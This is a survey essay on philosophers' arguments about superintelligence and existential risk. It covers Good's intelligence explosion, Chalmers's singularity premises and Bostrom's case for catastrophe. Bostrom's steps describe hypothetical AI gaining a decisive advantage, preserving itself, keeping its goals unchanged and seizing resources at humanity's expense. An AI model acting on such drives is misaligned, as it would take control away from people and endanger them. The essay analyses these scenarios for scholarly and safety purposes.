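# Philosophers on superintelligence and existential risk from AI in the 2010s

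## The question, its vocabulary and the main texts

In the 2010s a number of academic philosophers took up two linked questions about artificial intelligence (AI): whether machines will far exceed human intelligence, and whether such machines could end humanity or permanently cripple it. People had already argued over both for decades, mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation devoted to the subject. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, discussed the first question at length in an academic journal. His article, *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), set out the argument for superintelligent machines as numbered premises, so that opponents could see what they had to deny. Four years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, which is mainly about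 the danger from such machines.

The technology changed a great deal during the debate. In 2010 AI programs could beat the world chess champion, recommend films and transcribe clear dictation, but each did only one job and none could reliably identify what an ordinary photograph showed. By 2019 learning systems had mastered the board game Go and the video games Dota and StarCraft II (Gabriel and Ghazavi 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*), though each still had a narrow range. In late 2026 a single general-purpose system can hold a conversation on almost any subject, write working software, solve research-level problems in mathematics and carry out hours of computer work with little supervision.

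### Good's argument

Most of the literature goes back to one paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Since humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this sequence an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make.

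The argument concerns what each machine could do. To conclude that an explosion will actually happen, one must add, as Chalmers does, that each machine in turn does what it is capable of. A war, a ban or lack of interest could break the sequence. The argument also does not establish the size of the steps. If each improvement were smaller than the last, the sequence could go on forever and still level off not far above the human level.

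Good (1962) had already published a more homely version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, that of a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. At this point Good expected an "explosive" development of science, far faster than any before. He thought a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

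He was hopeful, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But his famous sentence about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Chalmers omits when he quotes it. Much of Bostrom's book is about whether anyone could ensure this. The worry is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes a 1951 text in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and at some stage to take control.

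### The speed explosion

A second idea often accompanies Good's and is easily confused with it. It starts from the observation that the processing speed of computers doubles at regular intervals. Suppose the interval is two years, and human-level AIs now do the engineering. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of design work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. Chalmers takes this series from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of AI who was active on internet forums.

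The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4. After *n* doublings, the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start, and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. If the doublings never stop, the machines' speed therefore exceeds every finite level within four years.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a more careful version a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers. He then wrote two equations:

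d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

According to the first, the community grows as fast as money can buy artificial members for it. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers at work on it. Solomonoff took the human community alone to double the power per dollar every four years, which sets *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, *c* is 2 and the doubling takes two years. Together the equations give

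d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The square matters because a quantity that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas one that grows in proportion to its size is exponential and stays finite at every date. With *R* = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the initial price would buy capacity equal to the entire human community, Solomonoff found that this date is a little over four and a half years away. With a tenth of the spending it is about eleven years away, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long.

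Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He remarked that an infinity in science usually means the equations break down near that point, and he said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered. Still, he thought it very likely that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of the middle case.

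Good's intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent. A machine that thought exactly as a competent engineer does, but a million times faster, would get through a century of that engineer's thinking in under an hour. The engineer could still have reached every one of its ideas, given enough time. As Chalmers uses the terms, an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Intelligence could also grow without the design cycle getting shorter. If each generation of machines were 10% more intelligent than the last and always took two calendar years to design, intelligence would rise nearly elevenfold in fifty years, on any scale where such multiples make sense.

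The difference between speed and smartness came up early. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, Yudkowsky (1996) claimed that repeatedly doubling speed is enough to outrun a task, however steeply its difficulty rises, without any "enhanced smartness". The economist Robin Hanson replied in the same thread the next day (Hanson 1996). His first point was that computer power does not equal smartness.

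Growth in speed and growth in intelligence would reinforce each other if they occurred together. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If every successor could do the same, there would be infinitely many generations within four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would increase without bound. He grants that this is physically impossible, but concludes that both might rise to their physical limits, and that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

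### What "singularity" means

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. By then it had several meanings, which Chalmers sorts by strength. In the loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, which is close to the one in mathematics and physics, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in the four-year example. In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion or any infinity. Chalmers regards this as the core meaning and uses the word only in this sense.

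The choice of definition affects what counts as an objection. Physical limits rule out a singularity in the strict sense but not in the moderate sense. Evidence of rapid technological progress supports a singularity in the loose sense, but on its own it is little help in judging whether machines will design better machines. Definitions also differ in how much they cover the aftermath. The philosopher David Thorstad, a later critic, adds a claim about power to the claim about intelligence by describing the singularity as a discontinuity in history beyond which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

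### Other terms

In his premises, Chalmers uses "AI" to mean human-level AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls "superintelligence", is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had defined superintelligence differently, as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and social skill. A machine far ahead of us in mathematics but hopeless at dealing with people would not qualify. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse assumes that mice, people and machines can be placed on a single scale, which he acknowledges is a simplification. Neither definition requires consciousness. For his argument, Chalmers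 measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, because machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life.

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Chalmers, following a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, requires enough internal detail to reproduce the approximate patterns of the brain's behaviour. The method interests philosophers partly because it might produce human-level AI by copying the brain's parts and their interactions, before anyone has a general theory of intelligence. When the aim is to transfer a person to the computer, the process is usually called "uploading". In the last part of his article, Chalmers discusses whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

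An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. The second part of the definition matters for AI because it might cover a future in which people survive under machines they can never remove. The definition excludes a war that kills half of humanity if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

### Bostrom's case in five steps

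*Superintelligence* is a long book with many qualifications, but its central case runs as a chain. The review by Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, follows it in roughly this order:

1. Superintelligence is possible. Bostrom surveys several routes, among them AI, accelerated brain emulations, genetic enhancement of humans and networks of people and machines. He thinks AI the most plausible, because one can copy and edit software and add memory and processing power to it, none of which is easy with a brain.
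2. The takeoff, meaning the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, may be fast. Bostrom allows that it could be slow. His reason for taking the quicker cases seriously is that an AI might at some point become the main contributor to its own improvement, an idea he expresses in a simple growth equation.
3. The first system may gain a decisive advantage. If one project pulled far enough ahead of all the others, its AI could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.
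4. Its goals may be almost anything. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had stated two years before the book: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's illustration is an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose one aim in life is to count the blades of grass in a yard.
5. Most goals would lead it to acquire resources at our expense. Agents with very different final goals would still find many of the same means useful, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gathering resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Humans depend on some of the same resources, and could also get in the way.

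Bostrom concludes that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic unless people take great care over the system's goals. The first two steps of his argument largely match Chalmers's premises, and the other three introduce the danger. In steps 2 and 3 he claims only what *may* happen, so a critic who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely has not yet contradicted him. They disagree about how much weight the possibility deserves.

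### The main texts, by date

- 2010: Chalmers's article appears in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and it treats in turn the argument for an intelligence explosion, ways to make a good outcome more likely, and the place of humans afterwards.
- 2012: The same journal gives two issues to a symposium on the article. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* as guest editor, lists philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, Jesse Prinz and Susan Schneider beside AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist and a physicist. In his answer to them, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counts 26 contributions.
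- 2012: Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edit *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of scientific and philosophical assessments.
- 2012: Bostrom publishes "The Superintelligent Will" in the journal *Minds and Machines*, with the two theses about goals that reappear in the book.
- 2014: Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2014 to 2017: Reviews and rebuttals follow. Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace question the fast takeoff online before the end of 2014. Brundage's largely favourable review comes out in 2015, and in the same year the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests in an interview that AI research may run into a wall of complexity.
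- 2019: Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, publishes *Human Compatible*. His concern, in a passage that Gabriel and Ghazavi quote, is that we may "perhaps inadvertently" give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own".

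## Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers first puts the argument in two steps: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He then splits the first step in two and adds time limits and a proviso about "defeaters". Critics mostly discuss this longer version:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
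3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification. The conclusion follows from them, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which he still counts as within centuries, allowing an extra century or so. These limits are deliberately cautious, since many enthusiasts expected human-level AI within decades and some thought the last step might take days. Without any limits, a critic could accept the conclusion but expect superintelligence to be a million years away.

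For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. The wars, bans and lack of interest that could interrupt Good's sequence of machines all count. A law of nature that capped intelligence at the human level would not, because the machines would then lack the capacity in the first place, and one of the premises would be false. If a defeater were instead anything that prevented a singularity, such a law would count, and so would steeply diminishing returns to research. The conclusion would then be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is nearly a tautology.

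It is sometimes unclear whether a system lacks a capacity or has one that a defeater prevents it from using. If AI+ systems knew how to build better ones but could not get enough energy, one could describe them either way. Chalmers thinks little depends on how one classifies such cases. That seems right for the logic of the argument, but the more obstacles one counts as defeaters, the less one can predict from the conclusion.

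The definition also leaves Chalmers less to prove. He assumes that people who have a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use that capacity. So to show that there will be AI absent defeaters, he only has to show that we will have the capacity to create it.

### The equivalence premise: there will be AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument runs:

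(i) The human brain is a machine.

(ii) Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.

(iii) If we emulate it, there will be AI.

(iv) Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees no good evidence that the brain is an exception. In support of (ii), he claims that we can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine made up of them, as closely as we like. He also points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. Step (iii) is nearly true by definition, since an emulation must approximately reproduce the brain's behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. John Searle, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus have attacked the argument on grounds from the theory of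 mind.

The weak spot is the time limit in (ii). A simulation could be possible in principle but take twenty thousand years rather than two hundred. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers says he thinks we will probably be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the overall architecture of the brain, and a third century for the body and its environment. He admits that these are rough guesses and not science.

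The evolutionary argument is shorter. Its premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could do it, we can do it before long. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. The second premise rests on the idea that people should be much faster than evolution because they have some foresight and it has none. An opponent might reply that evolution needed supernatural help or enormous luck. Chalmers therefore suggests that both premises refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". The opponent must then deny the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

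### Was evolution lucky?

The possibility that evolution produced human intelligence through enormous luck turned out to be harder to dismiss than the possibility of a miracle. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the evolutionary argument in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a contribution to the symposium on Chalmers's article. They distinguish two versions. The first holds that because evolution, a blind process, succeeded, the problem is not too hard in general, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second holds that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer.

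Rerunning evolution looks hopeless without large shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom estimate, deliberately on the high side, that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, including 10²⁴ in insects. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The most powerful supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had been improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, so a century at that pace would add about fifteen factors of ten and only just approach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. But this might save 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing among these figures.

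That leaves the general version, which requires that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who is around to ask will find that it evolved on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because we could not have observed a failure. It seems to follow that we can infer nothing from our own existence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

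Whether it does follow depends on a dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable class. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. She should therefore have thought tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she learned her room number. Learning the number shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so she ends at even odds.

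If we use only the self-sampling assumption, with a reference class that contains only evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If we add the self-indication assumption, our existence becomes overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no data may look suspicious. The same reasoning implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

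A reader who rejects self-indication for that reason has to look at the details of Earth's history. The selection effect guarantees only that each necessary step happened once, on the line that led to humans, and not that anything similar happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have good memories and use tools, and crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. So it was probably not a fluke that fairly intelligent animals evolved from ones with simple nervous systems. This evidence does not cover the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom count among the features that evolved only once, or the later evolution of human-level intelligence, which no other living species has reached.

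The timing of human evolution gives a second clue. A step is "hard" if it would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. In a model proposed by the physicist Brandon Carter and developed by Hanson, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly four-fifths of Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence appears at all, the share where it appears that early is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. With seven hard steps, this is 21%. With a hundred, it is about two in ten billion, so there were probably fewer than a hundred. By similar reasoning, at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was, and three or four could be enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

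Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. Those who accept self-indication can ignore the effect, and for others the evidence from other species and from timing gives moderate support. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and agreed about octopuses. But he was worried enough about selection effects and the complexity of evolutionary history to rely mainly on the emulation argument, which would be enough to establish the premise if sound.

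History since then has followed neither model closely. The most capable systems of late 2026 come from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as one possible route alongside emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming, the only one of the four he doubted. Their abilities are now better evidence for the equivalence premise than either of his arguments. Whether they already satisfy it depends partly on how one compares an average human with a machine that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

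### The extension premise: from AI to AI+

The case for the extension premise starts from the way computing products go out of date. People soon improve almost any program, and Chalmers expects the same of a human-level AI. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if one can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He then argues:

(i) If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.

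(ii) If it comes from an extendible method, we will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend the method.

(iii) Extending the method will yield an AI+.

(iv) Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.

Chalmers says that (ii) and (iii) follow from the definition of an extendible method, which leaves (i) to defend. Premise (i) is not trivial, because people usually create human-level intelligence by having children, and nobody knows how to improve that method so that it produces geniuses, though genetic engineering might change this. Plain brain emulation has the same limitation. Making a crude emulation more faithful may bring its performance up to that of the original brain, but once the two behave alike, copying the brain more faithfully adds no intelligence.

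Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the equivalence premise, but emulation is not by itself an extendible method, which the next premise requires. He answers that a non-extendible method would soon lead to an extendible one. Emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and engineers could modify the emulations or use them to learn how thinking works. He also thinks that if AI is possible at all, some process of learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it, and such a method would be extendible because people could improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

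Premise (iii) also has a gap. Chalmers's AI need only match an average human, whereas an AI+ must exceed the most intelligent one. A method could be easy to improve a little and still reach its limit before producing an AI+. The premise is best read as claiming that the method can be extended at least that far. This is a modest demand compared with what the argument requires next, and Chalmers later stresses that he needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility here. One could object that humans already stand at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. He finds neither very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if the limit fell right at the human level.

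AI+ might also come from enhancing human brains, for example with implants. Chalmers counts a brain with non-biological parts as artificial and compares it with the brains of today's humans, so an enhanced person could qualify as an AI+. He expects enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core probably limits speed.

### The amplification premise: from AI+ to AI++

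Here Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, human or machine. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ created and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Then:

(i) If there is an AI+, there is an AI₁.

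(ii) For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.

(iii) If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

(iv) Therefore, if there is an AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Step (i) is true by definition. The fixed size of δ rules out a series of ever smaller improvements that levels off, since those improvements would eventually be smaller than δ. The rest of the argument depends on (ii). AI₀ was able to create AI₁. Suppose that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can always create something significantly more intelligent than its creator could. Then AI₁ can create AI₂, a system at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, and the same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃.

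Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, the thesis that whenever intelligence rises, or at least rises in the right way, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. It only has to hold for one type of system that we can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundredfold. If each generation is 1.1 times as capable as the last, capability grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations. A hundredfold increase then takes 49 generations, since capability is about 97 times the starting level after 48 and about 107 times after 49. If each gain were instead half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), capability would never rise more than about 21% above the starting level.

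Forty-nine generations would fit within decades at one year each, but at ten years each they would take nearly five centuries, and the premise as Chalmers states it would fail. To justify "soon after," he must therefore also assume that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than our brains and so complete each design cycle much faster than we do.

Chalmers's positive case for the proportionality thesis is brief. He expects a 10% gain in intellectual ability to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. As evidence, he says that a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person enabled Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

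Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this example is too weak to support the premise. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is poor evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad thinks that restating the example in terms of design ability alone would not fix it, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

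These objections are good, but they remove a reason to believe the proportionality thesis without showing that it is false. Chalmers considers the question open. In his reply, he said that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

### The choice of scale

Whether a gain in intelligence is a hundredfold depends on the scale used to measure it, so the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. If the first machine in the example above scores 10 and each generation multiplies the score by 1.1, the score after 49 generations is about 1,067. If the scale is instead the logarithm (to base 10) of that score, the first machine scores 1 and the last about 3.03. The first step is then a gain of 4.1% and the forty-ninth a gain of 1.4%. The same machines therefore show steady proportional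 growth on the first scale but diminishing returns on the second, where it would take 2,392 generations to reach a hundred times the first machine's score.

Chalmers concedes that almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He responds by admitting only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence, so that we would recognise a system with a superintelligent score as far more intelligent than humans.

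This blocks arbitrary rescaling. It also means that a defender has to supply a single scale on which each generation improves on the last by a constant factor and some attainable multiple of the human score really is superintelligence. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Stretching the scale keeps the steps large, but a hundredfold gain may then amount to little, while compressing it makes a hundredfold gain enormous but shrinks the steps. We can judge by intuition that a person is more intelligent than a mouse, but we can't obviously judge how many times more, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

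### Doing without intelligence

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single property that can be placed on a scale. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines them, but only by comparing their intelligence with that of people and mice. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence.

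The argument needs two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, which means roughly that the more of it a system has, the more of it that system can give to the systems it creates. *H* is a capacity we care about for its own sake. In Chalmers's example, *G* is programming ability and *H* is some specific reasoning ability.

To make this exact, he represents a capacity by a function that assigns a positive number to each system, with a higher number for a greater capacity. *G* strictly tracks *H* if, whenever *G*(*a*) is greater than *G*(*b*),

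*H*(*a*)/*H*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*)

Under strict tracking, a system with twice the *G* has at least twice the *H*. Loose tracking requires only that for any level of *H*, there is some level of *G* above which every system of the relevant type exceeds that level of *H*. If *H* rose by one point each time *G* grew tenfold, *G* would track *H* loosely but not strictly.

Now let *G*′(*x*) be the highest value of *G* that *x* could give to a system it created. *G* is self-amplifying relative to us if we can create something with more *G* than we have, and if *G* strictly tracks *G*′ in the line of ever more capable systems that starts with us. Suppose our programming ability is 1 and we can build a system with 1.1. That system has 1.1 times our *G*, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.1 times our *G*′ and can build a system with 1.21. In general, if δ is *G*(AI₁)/*G*(AI₀), then

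*G*′(AI₁) ≥ δ*G*′(AI₀) ≥ δ*G*(AI₁)

The right-hand inequality holds because AI₀ created AI₁, so AI₀'s *G*′ is at least as high as AI₁'s *G*. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own *G*, and the step repeats. Absent defeaters, *G* grows without limit. If *G* loosely tracks *H*, *H* also grows without limit. In Chalmers's illustration, a hundredfold gain in *H* requires a thousandfold gain in *G*. At 10% a generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold gain in *G*.

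The reformulation separates questions that are conflated under the word "intelligence." We care about many capacities, such as doing science, making weapons, keeping the peace and being happy, but most of them do not amplify themselves. These will explode only if they are suitably connected to something that amplifies itself. Chalmers finds such a connection more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that the connection can be indirect, since great designers need not be happy themselves but may be better at creating happy systems if they choose to.

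The more general argument has drawbacks with either kind of tracking. Loose tracking implies no timetable, because the amount of *G* needed for a worthwhile gain in *H* could be astronomical. Strict tracking is the proportionality thesis applied to programming ability. It still compares ratios, so it has the same problem of scale. We can often tell which of two programmers is better, but it is much less clear what it means for one to be exactly 1.1 times as good.

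People nevertheless now look for signs of self-amplification in programming and AI research. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts disagree with him, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples that fall between these positions. Researchers have used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, both small parts of the work of building AI. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include gains that quickly fizzle out.

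In Chalmers's terms, such examples suggest that machines can contribute to raising *G*. They do not show that *G* strictly tracks *G*′, which would require a series of generations whose gains kept pace with one another. A philosopher can accept that machines contribute while doubting that such a series will occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position. It grants that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but argues that recursive self-improvement could still change what AI systems can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

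## Obstacles to an intelligence explosion and the 2012 exchange

After setting out his premises, Chalmers asks what could stop the explosion. He starts from the version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence, only on a capacity, *G*, that amplifies itself and increases other capacities along with it. There may be no such self-amplifying capacity (a structural obstacle), the capacities that people care about may not rise with it (a correlation obstacle), or those capacities may go unused (a manifestation obstacle). Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters mentioned in his premises.

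A structural obstacle makes one of the premises false. A correlation obstacle allows *G* to explode but makes the explosion less interesting. A manifestation obstacle does not damage the argument, which concludes only that superintelligence will arrive absent defeaters. Chalmers thought he had no knockdown argument against any of the three. He was inclined to think manifestation obstacles the most serious, and his argument, even if sound, leaves open whether they will prevent superintelligence.

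### Structural obstacles

One potential obstacle is that humans may already be at or near the highest possible level of intelligence. Chalmers grants that physics and the theory of computation may set some limit, but sees little reason to think it is close to the human level. Evolution produced human brains only recently, and it would be surprising if it had happened to reach the limit just then. In his 2012 reply, he adds that the space of possible computations is vast and that evolution's path through it was not directed at intelligence.

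There might also be higher levels of intelligence that humans have no means of creating, which Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff. He replies that the arguments for the first two premises already give some reason to think we can emulate brains and then improve on them. He adds that the process could start from a system much less intelligent than a human, provided it could improve itself or design a better successor, and so on. But he knows of no clear example of such a system, and humans remain the best candidate for a starting point.

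A related worry is that designers who improve a system only by small changes, keeping each change that helps, may reach a design that every small change makes worse, even though far better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this less likely because intelligent systems can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many paths out of any given design. Designers can also use what he calls "hill-leaping", which means noticing a promising kind of design that is quite different from the current one and going straight to it. He allows that some designs may be unreachable by either method, but expects the two together to lead far beyond ordinary human abilities.

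Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, described earlier, intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, and levels off about 21% above where it started.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Halving them each time is a severe assumption. Every case in the table starts with a gain of 10%, and only the ratio of each gain to the previous one varies.

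| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Level at which intelligence settles (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.65 |
| 95% | 7.0 |
| 98% | about 130 |
| 99% | about 17,000 |

Chalmers's amplification premise, with its fixed minimum step δ, is false in every row, since the gains eventually fall below any fixed δ. In the last two rows, however, the machines still pass the hundredfold mark that he suggests for superintelligence. At 98% they need 144 generations, compared with 49 if the gains do not shrink. Returns can also diminish without imposing a ceiling. If the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Neither diminishing returns nor continued growth is therefore enough to settle whether there will be superintelligence.

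Chalmers suspects that the gains would grow, but his evidence is the comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad criticised him for relying on a single early observation and for confusing intelligence with the ability to design. Sceptics can accept that returns were high at some point in the history of computing, since they deny only that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Chalmers had also acknowledged that his thesis could fail if more intelligent systems are not better designers, so he needs evidence that they are.

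The example also doesn't show how much better a machine a better designer would produce. The proportionality thesis compares the ratio between two designers with the ratio between the things they design. If the average person designs nothing, the second ratio is infinite or undefined, whatever the size of Turing's advantage. Estimating a rate would require pairs of designers who both produced working machines, and a way to score both the designers and the machines.

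Chalmers argues that even if returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. In the 2012 reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He says it would be many levels beyond us, if not as far as we are beyond a mouse then at least as far as we are beyond a dog. Such a being would work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce plutonium, which nobody can do in a second by thinking faster. The argument also shifts slightly away from intelligence, because Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, though that may make little difference to people who have to live with such a being.

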